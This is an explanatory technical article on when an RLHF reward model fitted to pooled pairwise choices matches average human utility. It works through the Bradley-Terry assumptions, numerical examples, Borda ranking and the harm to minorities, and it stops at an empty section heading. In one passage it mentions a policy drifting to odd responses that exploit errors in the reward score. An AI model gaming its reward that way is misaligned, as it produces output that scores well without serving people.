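# When an RLHF reward model equals average human utility: the assumptions and how each can fail

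## How a reward model is fitted to human choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, now usually a large language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a scoring function, called the reward model, to many such choices, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

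RLHF grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces that history and the later change of name. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a designer to define in advance the reward that an agent should maximise. This is easy for a board game, but nobody knows how to do it for a helpful answer, and training on a badly chosen reward tends to produce agents that score well without doing the job.

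A reward model gives each response a single score, although it is fitted to the choices of many people who often disagree. Whether that score can be read as average utility depends on how people choose and on how the fitting procedure handles their disagreements. Average utility here means how much the people whom the system serves favour the response on average, with strong feelings counting for more than weak ones.

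### From prompts to pooled choices

Training starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text and on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Demonstrations are expensive, and matters of tone or tact may have no single right answer. Developers therefore switch to comparisons, since comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to several language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The reward model is trained on a triple consisting of the prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response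 y⁻. The triple doesn't record whether the annotator cared about the name, the warning or the length, or how much they cared.

Developers then pool the triples from all annotators into one dataset. The standard procedure ignores who made each choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

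### From choices to a score

To turn choices into scores, one needs a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is random utility. Fix a prompt, and let u(y) be the utility of response y for some person, a number that is higher the more that person favours the response. When the moment comes to choose, the person acts on u(y) + ξ, where ξ is a random term standing for inattention, mood and the like, and picks whichever response has the larger total. The better response therefore wins often but not always, and it wins more often the larger the utility gap. A noise function F turns the gap into a probability:

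P(y chosen over y′) = F(u(y) − u(y′))

F rises with the gap, and F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so a gap of zero gives a coin toss.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the standard choice in RLHF. It takes F to be the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). That is the right function if the random terms are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution. The developer puts the reward model r(x, y) in the place of utility and looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This amounts to minimising the logistic loss, summed over all triples:

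L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

A triple adds almost nothing to the loss when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one. When the rejected response scores higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap.

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses and 73 choose the first. If d is the first response's score minus the second's, the loss is 73·log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + 27·log(1 + eᵈ). This is 69.3 at d = 0, 58.3 at d = 1 and 85.9 at d = 3. It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.73, so minimizing it puts the first response's score ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99 above the second's.

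Real datasets rarely look like this. A pair may get only one annotator, so the reward model has to estimate the share from similar pairs. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model). If developers trained only the new layer, fitting the reward model would be a logistic regression on differences in features, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice, developers train the entire network.

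The comparisons determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Because no annotator compared responses across prompts, a response scoring 3.2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response scoring 2.1 on another, unless something beyond the comparisons ties the two prompts together. The unit of the score comes from the noise in people's choices. A gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring response about 73 times in 100, and it takes a further argument to translate that gap into satisfaction or benefit.

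A count of 73 out of 100 can also arise in more than one way. Every annotator might mildly prefer the first response and choose it 73% of the time, or 73 annotators might always choose it and the other 27 never. The loss and the fitted gap of 1 are the same in both cases. That gap equals each annotator's utility gap in the first case, if the noise is logistic, but no annotator's in the second. Pooled choices with one judgement per person cannot distinguish the two cases.

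### Training the policy on the score

The language model in training is the policy, written π(y | x): the probability of response y given prompt x. Developers train it to raise the expected score while staying near a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it the policy may drift to odd responses that exploit errors in the score.

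If training reaches the exact optimum, the answer has a closed form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(β·r(x, y))

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect, so the scores don't need a fixed zero point, but the size of the gaps between them matters. Suppose the reference policy produces only two responses, equally often, and the first scores higher by 1. The trained policy then produces the first 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.3% of the time with β = 5. Halpern and colleagues warn that a seemingly minor error in the reward model can grow large at this stage.

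A reward model can match average utility only in how it orders responses, or also in the gaps between their scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) draw this distinction in *The Sign Estimator*. The order would be enough if training pushed without limit, so that the policy produced only the top-scoring response. At any ordinary β, the gaps also affect the policy, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can still yield different policies.

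### Why average utility

Write u_i(y) for the utility of response y to person i. Average utility is the mean over the target population, the people whom the reward model is supposed to represent:

ū(y) = E_i[u_i(y)]

If seven people in ten gain 1 from a response and three lose 5, its average utility ū is −0.8, although most people like it. Aouad and colleagues think a reward model should recover ū, partly because the policy objective is an expectation, so averaging over responses and then over people gives the same result as averaging over people first. A policy trained on ū therefore maximises the population's mean expected utility, minus the penalty for drift, and the developer doesn't need to know anything else about individuals.

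That explains why ū is the right input for someone who already wants to maximise average utility. The best-known argument for wanting to is the aggregation theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions for a fixed population:

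- The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- So does the ranking for each individual.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Given these, one can represent the overall ranking as a sum of individual utilities. Anyone who accepts the three conditions has to add.

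The reason is that expected utility is linear in probabilities. Suppose outcome D is exactly as good for each person as a fifty-fifty gamble between A and B. Everybody is indifferent between D and the gamble, so the overall ranking must place them level, and the overall utility of D must lie halfway between those of A and B. Only a weighted sum satisfies every constraint of this kind. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors supplied correct proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when the third condition is violated only slightly, the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum.

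Some people reject average utility as the target. The philosopher John Rawls argued that free and rational people would agree to judge a society by its worst-off members, whereas Harsanyi had imagined someone with an equal chance of being anyone, who would maximise the average. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports the critics' complaint that neither man could know that all rational people would accept his principle. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected more narrowly that Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that summarise how someone ranks gambles, and may not measure how well that person's life goes. Greaves replies that this dispute is largely about words, because "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one.

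In RLHF, the objection is harder to dismiss as a dispute about words. Harsanyi's theorem averages utilities derived from choices between gambles. Annotators instead choose between two definite pieces of text, and the Bradley-Terry model derives its utility scale from how inconsistently they choose. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these scales agree. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities are over sure outcomes while the theorem's are over lotteries. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert goes further and doubts that the axioms describe annotators at all, since their preferences drift over time, depend on framing and are sometimes circular.

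### Comparing utility between people

Adding people's utilities requires a common unit, and the aggregation theorem does not supply one. Suppose one reader's utility is 2 higher with a blunt answer than with a gentle one, and another reader's is 1 lower. The blunt answer has the higher total by 1. Now multiply the second reader's utilities by three. They still describe the same person, who would make the same choices between gambles, but the loss is now 3 and the gentle answer has the higher total by 1. Without a way to fix the scales relative to each other, the theorem gives only a weighted sum whose weights anyone may dispute.

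Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. This requires comparing how much utility each friend would gain from it. Averaging needs only comparisons of this kind. The friends' zero points don't have to match, which helps because a reward model doesn't provide a zero point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each person's utilities can be shifted by a different constant, but any scaling must use the same factor for everyone.

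Many economists, following Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, have denied that comparing one person's utility with another's means anything, because nobody can look into another mind. Harsanyi thought they exaggerated the difficulty for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. But he conceded that it is real, and perhaps insurmountable, for cultural tastes, such as some people's claimed love of an esoteric kind of abstract art. Many judgements about a language model's output, such as which poem or tone of voice is better, are closer to these cultural tastes than to ordinary pleasures and pains.

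Even for those who accept that utility can be compared between people, the result depends heavily on the unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several rival theories of welfare all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit they use. The Bradley-Terry model uses choice noise as the unit for everyone, so anyone who picks one response over another 73% of the time is assigned a utility gap of 1 between them. If a careful annotator and a distracted one care equally about a response, the careful one will seem to care more because their choices are less noisy.

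Interpreting a fitted score as average utility, ū, requires assumptions beyond a good fit. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone shares one utility function and one logistic noise function. If that is true, and the annotators represent the target population, differences in fitted scores equal differences in average utility. When people differ, this interpretation requires other assumptions: that deviations from the average are independent and cancel out, that the better response stays ahead despite noise, or that the deviations follow a normal distribution. Cancelling out is not enough by itself. Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the deviations are perfectly symmetric around the average and the standard fit still fails to recover the population's average preferences. Whether or not any of these assumptions holds, a fully flexible reward model with unlimited data ranks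 responses by their Borda score, the chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn competitor.

### How much current training rests on human comparisons

When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, developers can reward correctness without asking annotators. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and reports that almost everyone who trains on them uses pairs reduced to chosen and rejected for the Bradley-Terry loss. Some interfaces collect more detail, as in early work on Anthropic's Claude models, where annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale. The researchers then reduced these ratings to binary labels for the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. A 73% majority then enters the data as if it were unanimous, and the utility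 gap of 1 that it implies under Bradley-Terry can't be recovered.

Lambert writes in a companion chapter, *Preference Data*, that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he writes, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. Human data is expensive, as a contract of about $500,000 counts as one of the smaller ones, and many new teams instead use AI judges or a reward model that someone else trained.

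An AI judge is a language model that picks the better response in place of a human annotator. If its makers fitted it to pooled human labels, its choices reflect whatever those labels averaged, and so does a reward model trained on those choices. Using a written standard does not avoid the problem of combining different people's views. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses against a list of principles, but people with differing views still had to agree on the list, and Halpern and colleagues observe that someone must use discretion when two of the principles conflict.

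## The five assumptions and what each contributes

Each of the five assumptions justifies one step in a short derivation from pooled choices to average utility. They don't all have to hold at once, because the conditions on deviations matter only when people differ.

### From one person's choice to the pooled share

Fix a prompt and two responses, y and y′. Split each person's utility into the average and a deviation:

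(1) u_i(y) = ū(y) + ε_i(y)

This line requires no assumptions. The deviations average to zero over the target population because ū is that population's mean, but they average to zero over the annotators only if the annotators represent that population.

Now let person i choose. The choice depends on that person's own utility gap, which is the average gap Δ = ū(y) − ū(y′) plus a personal difference η_i = ε_i(y) − ε_i(y′):

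(2) P_i(y chosen over y′) = F_i(Δ + η_i)

The subscript on F_i allows each person a different noise function. In principle it could also differ from pair to pair, if some differences are harder to notice than others. Assumption three, the shared noise function, removes both possibilities:

(3) P_i(y chosen over y′) = F(Δ + η_i)

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a common way to relax this assumption. Annotator i chooses with probability σ(γ_i × gap), and a larger γ_i means more consistent choices. The standard fit in effect gives every annotator the same γ_i.

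Pooling the data averages over annotators. If developers assign pairs to annotators at random, the share of choices that go to y is

(4) p(y, y′) = E_i[F(Δ + η_i)]

The win share is the average of F over people's gaps, which generally differs from F of the average gap because F is curved. In the earlier example, seven people in ten gain 1 from a response and three lose 5. Against an alternative worth 0 to everybody, with logistic noise, that response wins a share of 0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−5), or about 51%, even though the average gap is −0.8. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) makes the general point that one comparison per person reveals the average of σ(gap), which can exceed one half for the response with the lower average utility.

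There are two ways to get Δ out of line 4. Assumption one, identical utility, sets every η_i to zero:

(5a) p(y, y′) = F(Δ)

Assumption two lets people differ but restricts how. Each person's deviations must be independent from one response to the next and drawn from one distribution, so that no response divides people more than another. The personal difference η_i then has the same distribution for every pair, and line 4 becomes

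(5b) p(y, y′) = G(Δ), where G(t) = E[F(t + η)]

G is an unknown curve, but it is the same for every pair. Without assumption two, each pair would have its own curve, and a response might get a larger share of choices because the curve is different rather than because the average gap is larger.

The fourth assumption, order-preserving noise, connects the share to the sign of the gap. If F rises with the gap and F(0) = ½, then under identical utility the better response wins more than half the time. G also rises with the gap, because it averages rising curves. G(0) is also ½, because η is the difference between two draws from one distribution and so is as likely to be +2 as −2.

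### From shares to scores

The fit doesn't simply read off the winner of each pair. It finds scores for all the responses together, and at the minimum of the loss they satisfy one equation for each response y:

(6) Σ_c σ(r(y) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(y, c)

Here c runs over the competing responses, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number y actually gets. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every competitor, so it also has more actual wins. The model's scores therefore rank responses by their Borda scores, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

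When every share equals G(Δ), a response with higher average utility does better against every competitor, so it collects more wins and gets a higher score. The scores therefore rank responses by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove this for independent deviations with a common distribution. The logistic function used in the fit need not match G.

The fitted reward model can rank responses wrongly even when the better response wins a majority in every pair. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example. Responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to everyone, but annotators notice some differences more readily than others. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so B gets the higher score (about 1.11 against 0.98, with C at 0). The assumption of a shared noise function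 fails here, because B and C differ in value by as much as A and B do, yet annotators favor B over C by a much larger majority.

The fifth assumption, normality, preserves the relative sizes of the average gaps. If the deviations and the choice noise are both normally distributed, G is F stretched horizontally, so a fit that uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one returns every average gap divided by the same constant.

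### A worked case

Suppose three responses have utilities 0, 1 and 2 for everybody, and the noise in people's choices is logistic. For either pair of responses whose utilities differ by 1, people choose the better one σ(1) = 73% of the time. They choose the response worth 2 over the response worth 0 σ(2) = 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model converts these shares back into score gaps of ln(0.731/0.269) = 1 and ln(0.881/0.119) = 2. With the lowest score set to 0, the reward model returns 0, 1 and 2, so each gap in score equals the corresponding gap in average utility.

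Now keep the averages and let people differ. Each person's utility for each response is 1 above the average or 1 below it, with equal chances and independently for each response. A personal gap then differs from the average gap by −2, 0 or +2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. For an average gap of 1,

p = ¼σ(3) + ½σ(1) + ¼σ(−1) ≈ 67%

For an average gap of 2, the share is 81%. A reward model fitted to these shares returns about 0, 0.72 and 1.44. The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink by 28%.

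The gaps shrink because F flattens at both ends. A person whose gap rises from 1 to 3 becomes only a little more likely to choose the better response, but a person whose gap falls from 1 to −1 becomes much less likely to choose it. The shrinkage also varies with the size of the gap, so no single correction factor restores all the gaps. An average gap of 5 would appear as about 4.2, a loss of 17%, if it were the only one in the data.

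### Four strengths of "equal"

The claim that a reward model equals average utility can mean four different things:

- The gaps are the same: r(y) − r(y′) = ū(y) − ū(y′) for every pair.
- The gaps are the same up to scale: r(y) − r(y′) = k(ū(y) − ū(y′)), with one positive k for every pair.
- The order is the same: r(y) > r(y′) exactly when ū(y) > ū(y′).
- A policy trained on r earns nearly as much average utility as the best policy would.

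If everyone has the same utility and the noise in their choices is logistic, the differences between the reward model's scores equal the differences in average utility. If people's deviations from the average and the noise are both normal, and the model is fitted with the matching curve, the score differences are proportional to the differences in average utility. If we assume only that the deviations are independent and share a common distribution, the scores are guaranteed only to rank responses in the same order as average utility.

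For policy training, the gaps between reward scores need to match the gaps in average utility only up to a constant factor. Scores affect the trained policy only through the product β·r, so if every gap is k times its true size, dividing β by k gives exactly the policy that average utility would have produced. Developers tune β anyway, so Aouad and colleagues treat recovery up to scale as enough to determine the whole family of policies. But k must be the same for every prompt. If people disagree more about poems than about recipes, the gaps for poems shrink more, and no single β corrects both. Training then changes the policy too little on poems, too much on recipes, or both.

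A reward model that ranks responses in the same order as average utility can still train a much worse policy than the utilities themselves would. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses equally often, with average utilities 0, 1 and 10. With β = 1, a policy trained on those utilities almost always produces the best response, and its average utility is 10.0. A policy trained on reward scores of 0, 1 and 1.1 produces the best response only 45% of the time, and its average utility is 4.9.

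Without the penalty for drift, the reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, but the policy then writes only the top-scoring response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls this preference collapse because it ignores what minorities preferred. With the penalty, Aouad and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that two reward models with the same order produce policies that also agree in order, provided the reference policy already gives better responses higher probability. Real reference policies rarely meet that condition, since a long answer has a low probability however good it is.

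A policy can also do nearly as well when the reward model ranks responses in the wrong order. If the reward model swaps two responses whose average utilities are 4 and 4.1, a policy that always writes the response worth 4 loses only 0.1. Such a reward model could be acceptable to someone who cares only about the policy's results, but not to someone who wants to read its scores as a measure of what people value.

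### Conditions that usually go unstated

The derivation treats p(y, y′) as known, which would require unlimited data. With 100 choices on a pair, the standard error of a fitted score gap of 1 is about 0.23. For a gap of 4 it is about 0.75, because the estimate depends on the roughly two annotators in 100 who choose the worse response. If nobody chooses a response, the loss keeps falling as its score falls, so no finite score minimizes the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores. The penalty preserves the Borda order but shrinks the gaps, even when all five assumptions hold.

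Even unlimited data cannot replace the assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations that choose without noise between a and b. Everyone values a at 0. In the first population, half the people value b at 3 and the other half at −1. In the second, half value b at 1 and the other half at −3. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, although the average utility of b is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Any method that uses only the choices must give the same answer for both populations, so its answer is wrong for at least one of them.

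The derivation also assumes that the reward model can assign any score to any response. A real network has to give similar responses related scores, and this restriction can cause errors that remain no matter how much data the network is trained on.

The remaining condition is coverage, which requires annotators to compare all pairs. Line 6 also requires them to compare each pair equally often. If the pooled choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, unequal coverage only makes the scores less precise, provided that a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if the choices don't follow the model, the fit is a compromise that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. Changing which pairs annotators see can then change the scores, even if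 nobody's preferences have changed.

It can even reverse the order of two responses. Take four responses with average utilities 0, 2, 4 and 4.1, and deviations of ±1 as before. Suppose annotators compare only three pairs: 4.1 with 2, 2 with 0, and 4 with 0. The model can fit these three shares exactly. It places 4.1 above 2 by 1.53 and 2 above 0 by 1.46, which puts 4.1 above 0 by 2.99. But it places 4 above 0 by 3.19, because one large gap shrinks proportionally less than two smaller ones. The response worth 4 therefore scores higher than the response worth 4.1, although independence, equal spread and the shared noise function all hold. The order would have been right if annotators had compared all six pairs equally often. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) finds that even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, whether the estimates converge on the true utilities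 depends critically on the pattern of comparisons.

Coverage is a further problem, because the policy writes responses that no annotator has seen. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* points out that a low training loss guarantees an accurate reward only where the training data is dense, and optimisation may lead the policy elsewhere. Raheja and Pochhi measure coverage by dividing how often a policy writes a response by how often that response appears in the data. Global coverage limits this ratio for every possible policy, while partial coverage limits it only for the best one. They report that methods that train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons need global coverage, while methods that generate new responses during training need only partial coverage.

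### How failure shows in data

One can check from the pooled shares alone whether a single score can reproduce them, by converting each share p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and adding these up around loops of responses. Xing proves that a single score can reproduce all the shares exactly if and only if every loop sums to zero. In the worked case with identical utilities, going from 2 to 1 to 0 and back to 2 gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. In Xing's example, the sum is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing also examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models, and found loops with nonzero sums that sampling noise could not explain.

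Passing this check is weak evidence that a score equals average utility. With deviations of ±1, the worked case gives 0.71 + 0.71 − 1.46, or about −0.03. The gaps have shrunk by more than a quarter, but detecting so small a sum would take roughly 60,000 choices per pair. A bias can also leave every loop summing to exactly zero. This happens if annotators favour familiar formats and their preference adds a fixed amount to each response's score. The reward model then includes the bias in its scores.

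To find out which assumption has failed, developers usually need the same person to judge the same pair several times. Such data is scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Most of the symptoms in the table would not be visible in that dataset.

| Assumption | What it contributes | Symptom of failure |
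|---|---|---|
| One: everyone has the same utility | Removes the deviations, so each share depends only on the average gap | Annotators disagree about a pair, and each repeats the same choice when shown it again |
| Two: deviations average to zero and are independent, with equal spread | Gives every pair the same curve G, so the order survives although the gaps shrink | Some responses divide annotators far more than others, or people who favour one response also favour similar ones |
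| Three: everyone's choices carry the same noise function | Gives all gaps one unit, across people and pairs | Some annotators contradict their own earlier choices much more often than others do |
| Four: noise does not reverse the order | Ties a majority to the sign of the utility gap | The majority changes sides when annotators get more time or see the responses in the opposite order |
| Five: deviations follow a normal distribution | With normal noise and a matching fit, shrinks all gaps by one factor | Estimates of individual utility gaps form clusters or have a long tail on one side |

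## Assumption one: everyone has the same utility

The first assumption sets every deviation to zero, so u_i(y) = ū(y) for every person i. Two annotators can then disagree about a pair only because of choice noise, and each might give the other's answer if asked again. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, objects that people can hold legitimately different opinions because their values differ.

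The assumption is trivially true when there is only one annotator. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted to one person's Bradley-Terry choices recovers how strongly that person favours each output relative to the others. With many annotators, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), the scores describe a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everybody's choices at once. This user may not resemble anyone in the population, and their utility may not be the average.

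### Seven people gain and three lose

The earlier example, in which 70% of people gain from a response and 30% lose, needs only one pair of responses to break the assumption. Let the gain be 1 and the loss 4, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everybody. The average utility of the response is 0.7·1 − 0.3·4 = −0.5. With logistic noise, the share of choices in its favour is

0.7·σ(1) + 0.3·σ(−4) ≈ 51.7%

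and the fitted score is ln(0.517/0.483) ≈ +0.07. The reward model reproduces the recorded share exactly, so nothing in the quality of the fit warns the developer that the sign is wrong.

Making the loss larger hardly changes the score:

| Loss to each person in the 30% | Average utility | Share choosing the response | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 59.2% | +0.37 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 54.8% | +0.19 |
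| 4 | −0.5 | 51.7% | +0.07 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | +0.05 |

People who lose 4 reject the response 98% of the time. If they lost 10, they would accept it about once in 22,000 choices, which would lower the pooled share choosing it by only half a percentage point. Aouad and colleagues use an example of this form to show that the harm to the population has no upper limit. If at least 68.4% of people gain 1, the score stays positive however much the others lose, because the people who gain are enough to bring the pooled share to one half (0.684·σ(1) ≈ 0.5).

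Aouad and colleagues also show that the standard fit can give less weight to people who care more. If utility is linear in the features of a response and the differences in features between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the fit returns a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the variance of their choices, averaged over pairs. For a single pair, the variance is 0.197 for someone with a utility gap of 1 between the responses and 0.018 for someone with a gap of 4, so the person who cares four times as much gets about an eleventh of the weight.

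The size of the error depends on how strong preferences are compared with choice noise. If we divide every utility in the example by ten, 70% of people gain 0.1 and 30% lose 0.4. The average is then −0.05, the share is 48.8% and the fitted score is −0.048, which is close to the average. The logistic curve is almost straight for gaps this small, and a straight curve would preserve averages. Disagreement by itself therefore causes limited error when everybody is close to indifferent, but it can cause larger errors when some people's preferences are strong enough to make their choices predictable.

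Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A company trains an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

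The sample is partly at fault, since the customers are richer than students in general. But a representative sample would not be enough. Suppose 80% of the students the company wants to serve have high incomes, and that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for each of them and raises it by 10 for each of the rest. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2, but only 41.5% of choices favour the answer that mentions it, so it would still get a negative score.

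### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

With more than two responses, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by Borda score. The proof doesn't depend on where the choices came from.

Fix a prompt, let annotators compare all pairs equally often, and let every response have its own freely adjustable score. With p(y, c) for the share of choices that favour y over c, the pair contributes

−p(y, c)·log σ(r(y) − r(c)) − p(c, y)·log σ(r(c) − r(y))

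to the loss. Raising r(y) slightly changes this at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(c)) − p(y, c), the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum these differences must sum to zero over all competitors c, which gives line 6 of the earlier derivation: the predicted wins of y equal its actual wins.

Now add ½ to both sides and treat it as a comparison of y with itself, for which σ(0) = ½. Define

f(t) = Σ_c σ(t − r(c))

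where the sum runs over every response, including y. The condition becomes f(r(y)) = ½ + (the wins of y). The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t because each of its terms does. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins, and so a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and report that Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it. All three assumed that choices followed the model. The theorem matters for RLHF because it holds even when choices don't follow the model.

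The reward model must be able to assign any score to each response. Micha finds that if the reward function is linear in a response's features, the Bradley-Terry fit can violate even Pareto optimality by ranking one response above another that everyone prefers.

For choices without noise, Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference between the Borda score and average utility using percentiles. Each person's utility gives a ranking of all the responses. A response's Borda score is its average percentile across these rankings, while average utility is the average of the utilities themselves. The Borda score therefore counts a response that would transform somebody's life the same as one that is merely somebody's favourite, because both are at the top of a person's ranking.

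They give an example with three responses:

- A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the other 40%.
- B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom get nothing from A.
- C is worth 2 to everybody.

Responses A, B and C have average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2. If people choose without noise, A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 90%. The majority therefore favours the response with the higher average utility in every pair. But B wins 65% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%, so the reward model wrongly ranks B above A.

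Xing's earlier example had almost the same three shares (60%, 60% and 88%), even though everyone in that population had the same utilities and simply noticed some differences more easily than others. Pooled shares like these therefore can't show whether people disagree or just pay uneven attention.

The order also depends on what else is in the pool, even though the average utilities of A and B stay the same. Without C, A comes first. A also comes first if C stays and the pool gains two paraphrases of B that everyone values exactly as they value B. Each version of B then wins only 57.5% of its comparisons, because it ties with its own copies. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially natural for language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings.

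Some people would still choose the Borda order on its merits. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, although critics complain that it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. These are reasons for wanting something other than average utility, but they don't show that the score measures average utility.

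### Why more comparisons do not help

Collecting more data makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. In the 70/30 example, the share from 100 comparisons could easily fall on either side of one half. With 10,000 comparisons from different people, the standard error is half a percentage point, so a share of 51.7% is more than three standard errors above one half. The developer can then be confident that the score is positive, even though the average utility is −0.5.

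A better fitting procedure can't recover average utility either, because different populations can produce identical data. The two populations from Siththaranjan and colleagues, described earlier, prove that when people choose without noise, any method that turns unlimited pooled comparisons into a fixed set of scores will rank some population's average utilities wrongly. Noise might seem to help, because under Bradley-Terry a person's consistency reveals how much they care.

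Gölz and colleagues show that this hope fails when each person supplies one comparison. Here is their construction with numbers. Suppose 19.9% of people value response A at 5 and every other response at 0. The remaining 80.1% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.5. Against any competitor, A receives a share of

0.199·σ(5) + 0.801·σ(−0.5) ≈ 50%

and the other responses also split 50–50 among themselves, since everybody is indifferent between them. The average utility of A is 0.99, and that of every other response is 0.40. But the data consist entirely of fair coin tosses. They would look the same if B were the special response, or if nobody cared about any of them. A method that picks a winner from a thousand such responses has one chance in a thousand of finding the best, whether or not it randomises.

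The cause is again the curve in F. Pooled choices give only the average of F(gap), which would determine the average gap if F were a straight line. With F(t) = ½ + t/20, for example, the 70/30 population would choose the response 47.5% of the time, and we could calculate the average gap of −0.5 from that share. But the logistic function flattens at both ends, so the same average of F can come from a few people with huge gaps or from many with small ones.

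*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the negative result beyond the logistic curve. It proves that if choice probabilities vary continuously with utility, no method can learn the ranking by average utility without information about the annotators, even with only two responses and two types of user. Collecting several choices from the same person can provide that information and make the ranking identifiable. Restrictions on the population can also help. If users' utilities deviate symmetrically around the average, the majority in each pair at least favours the response with higher average utility.

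### When majorities go round in a circle

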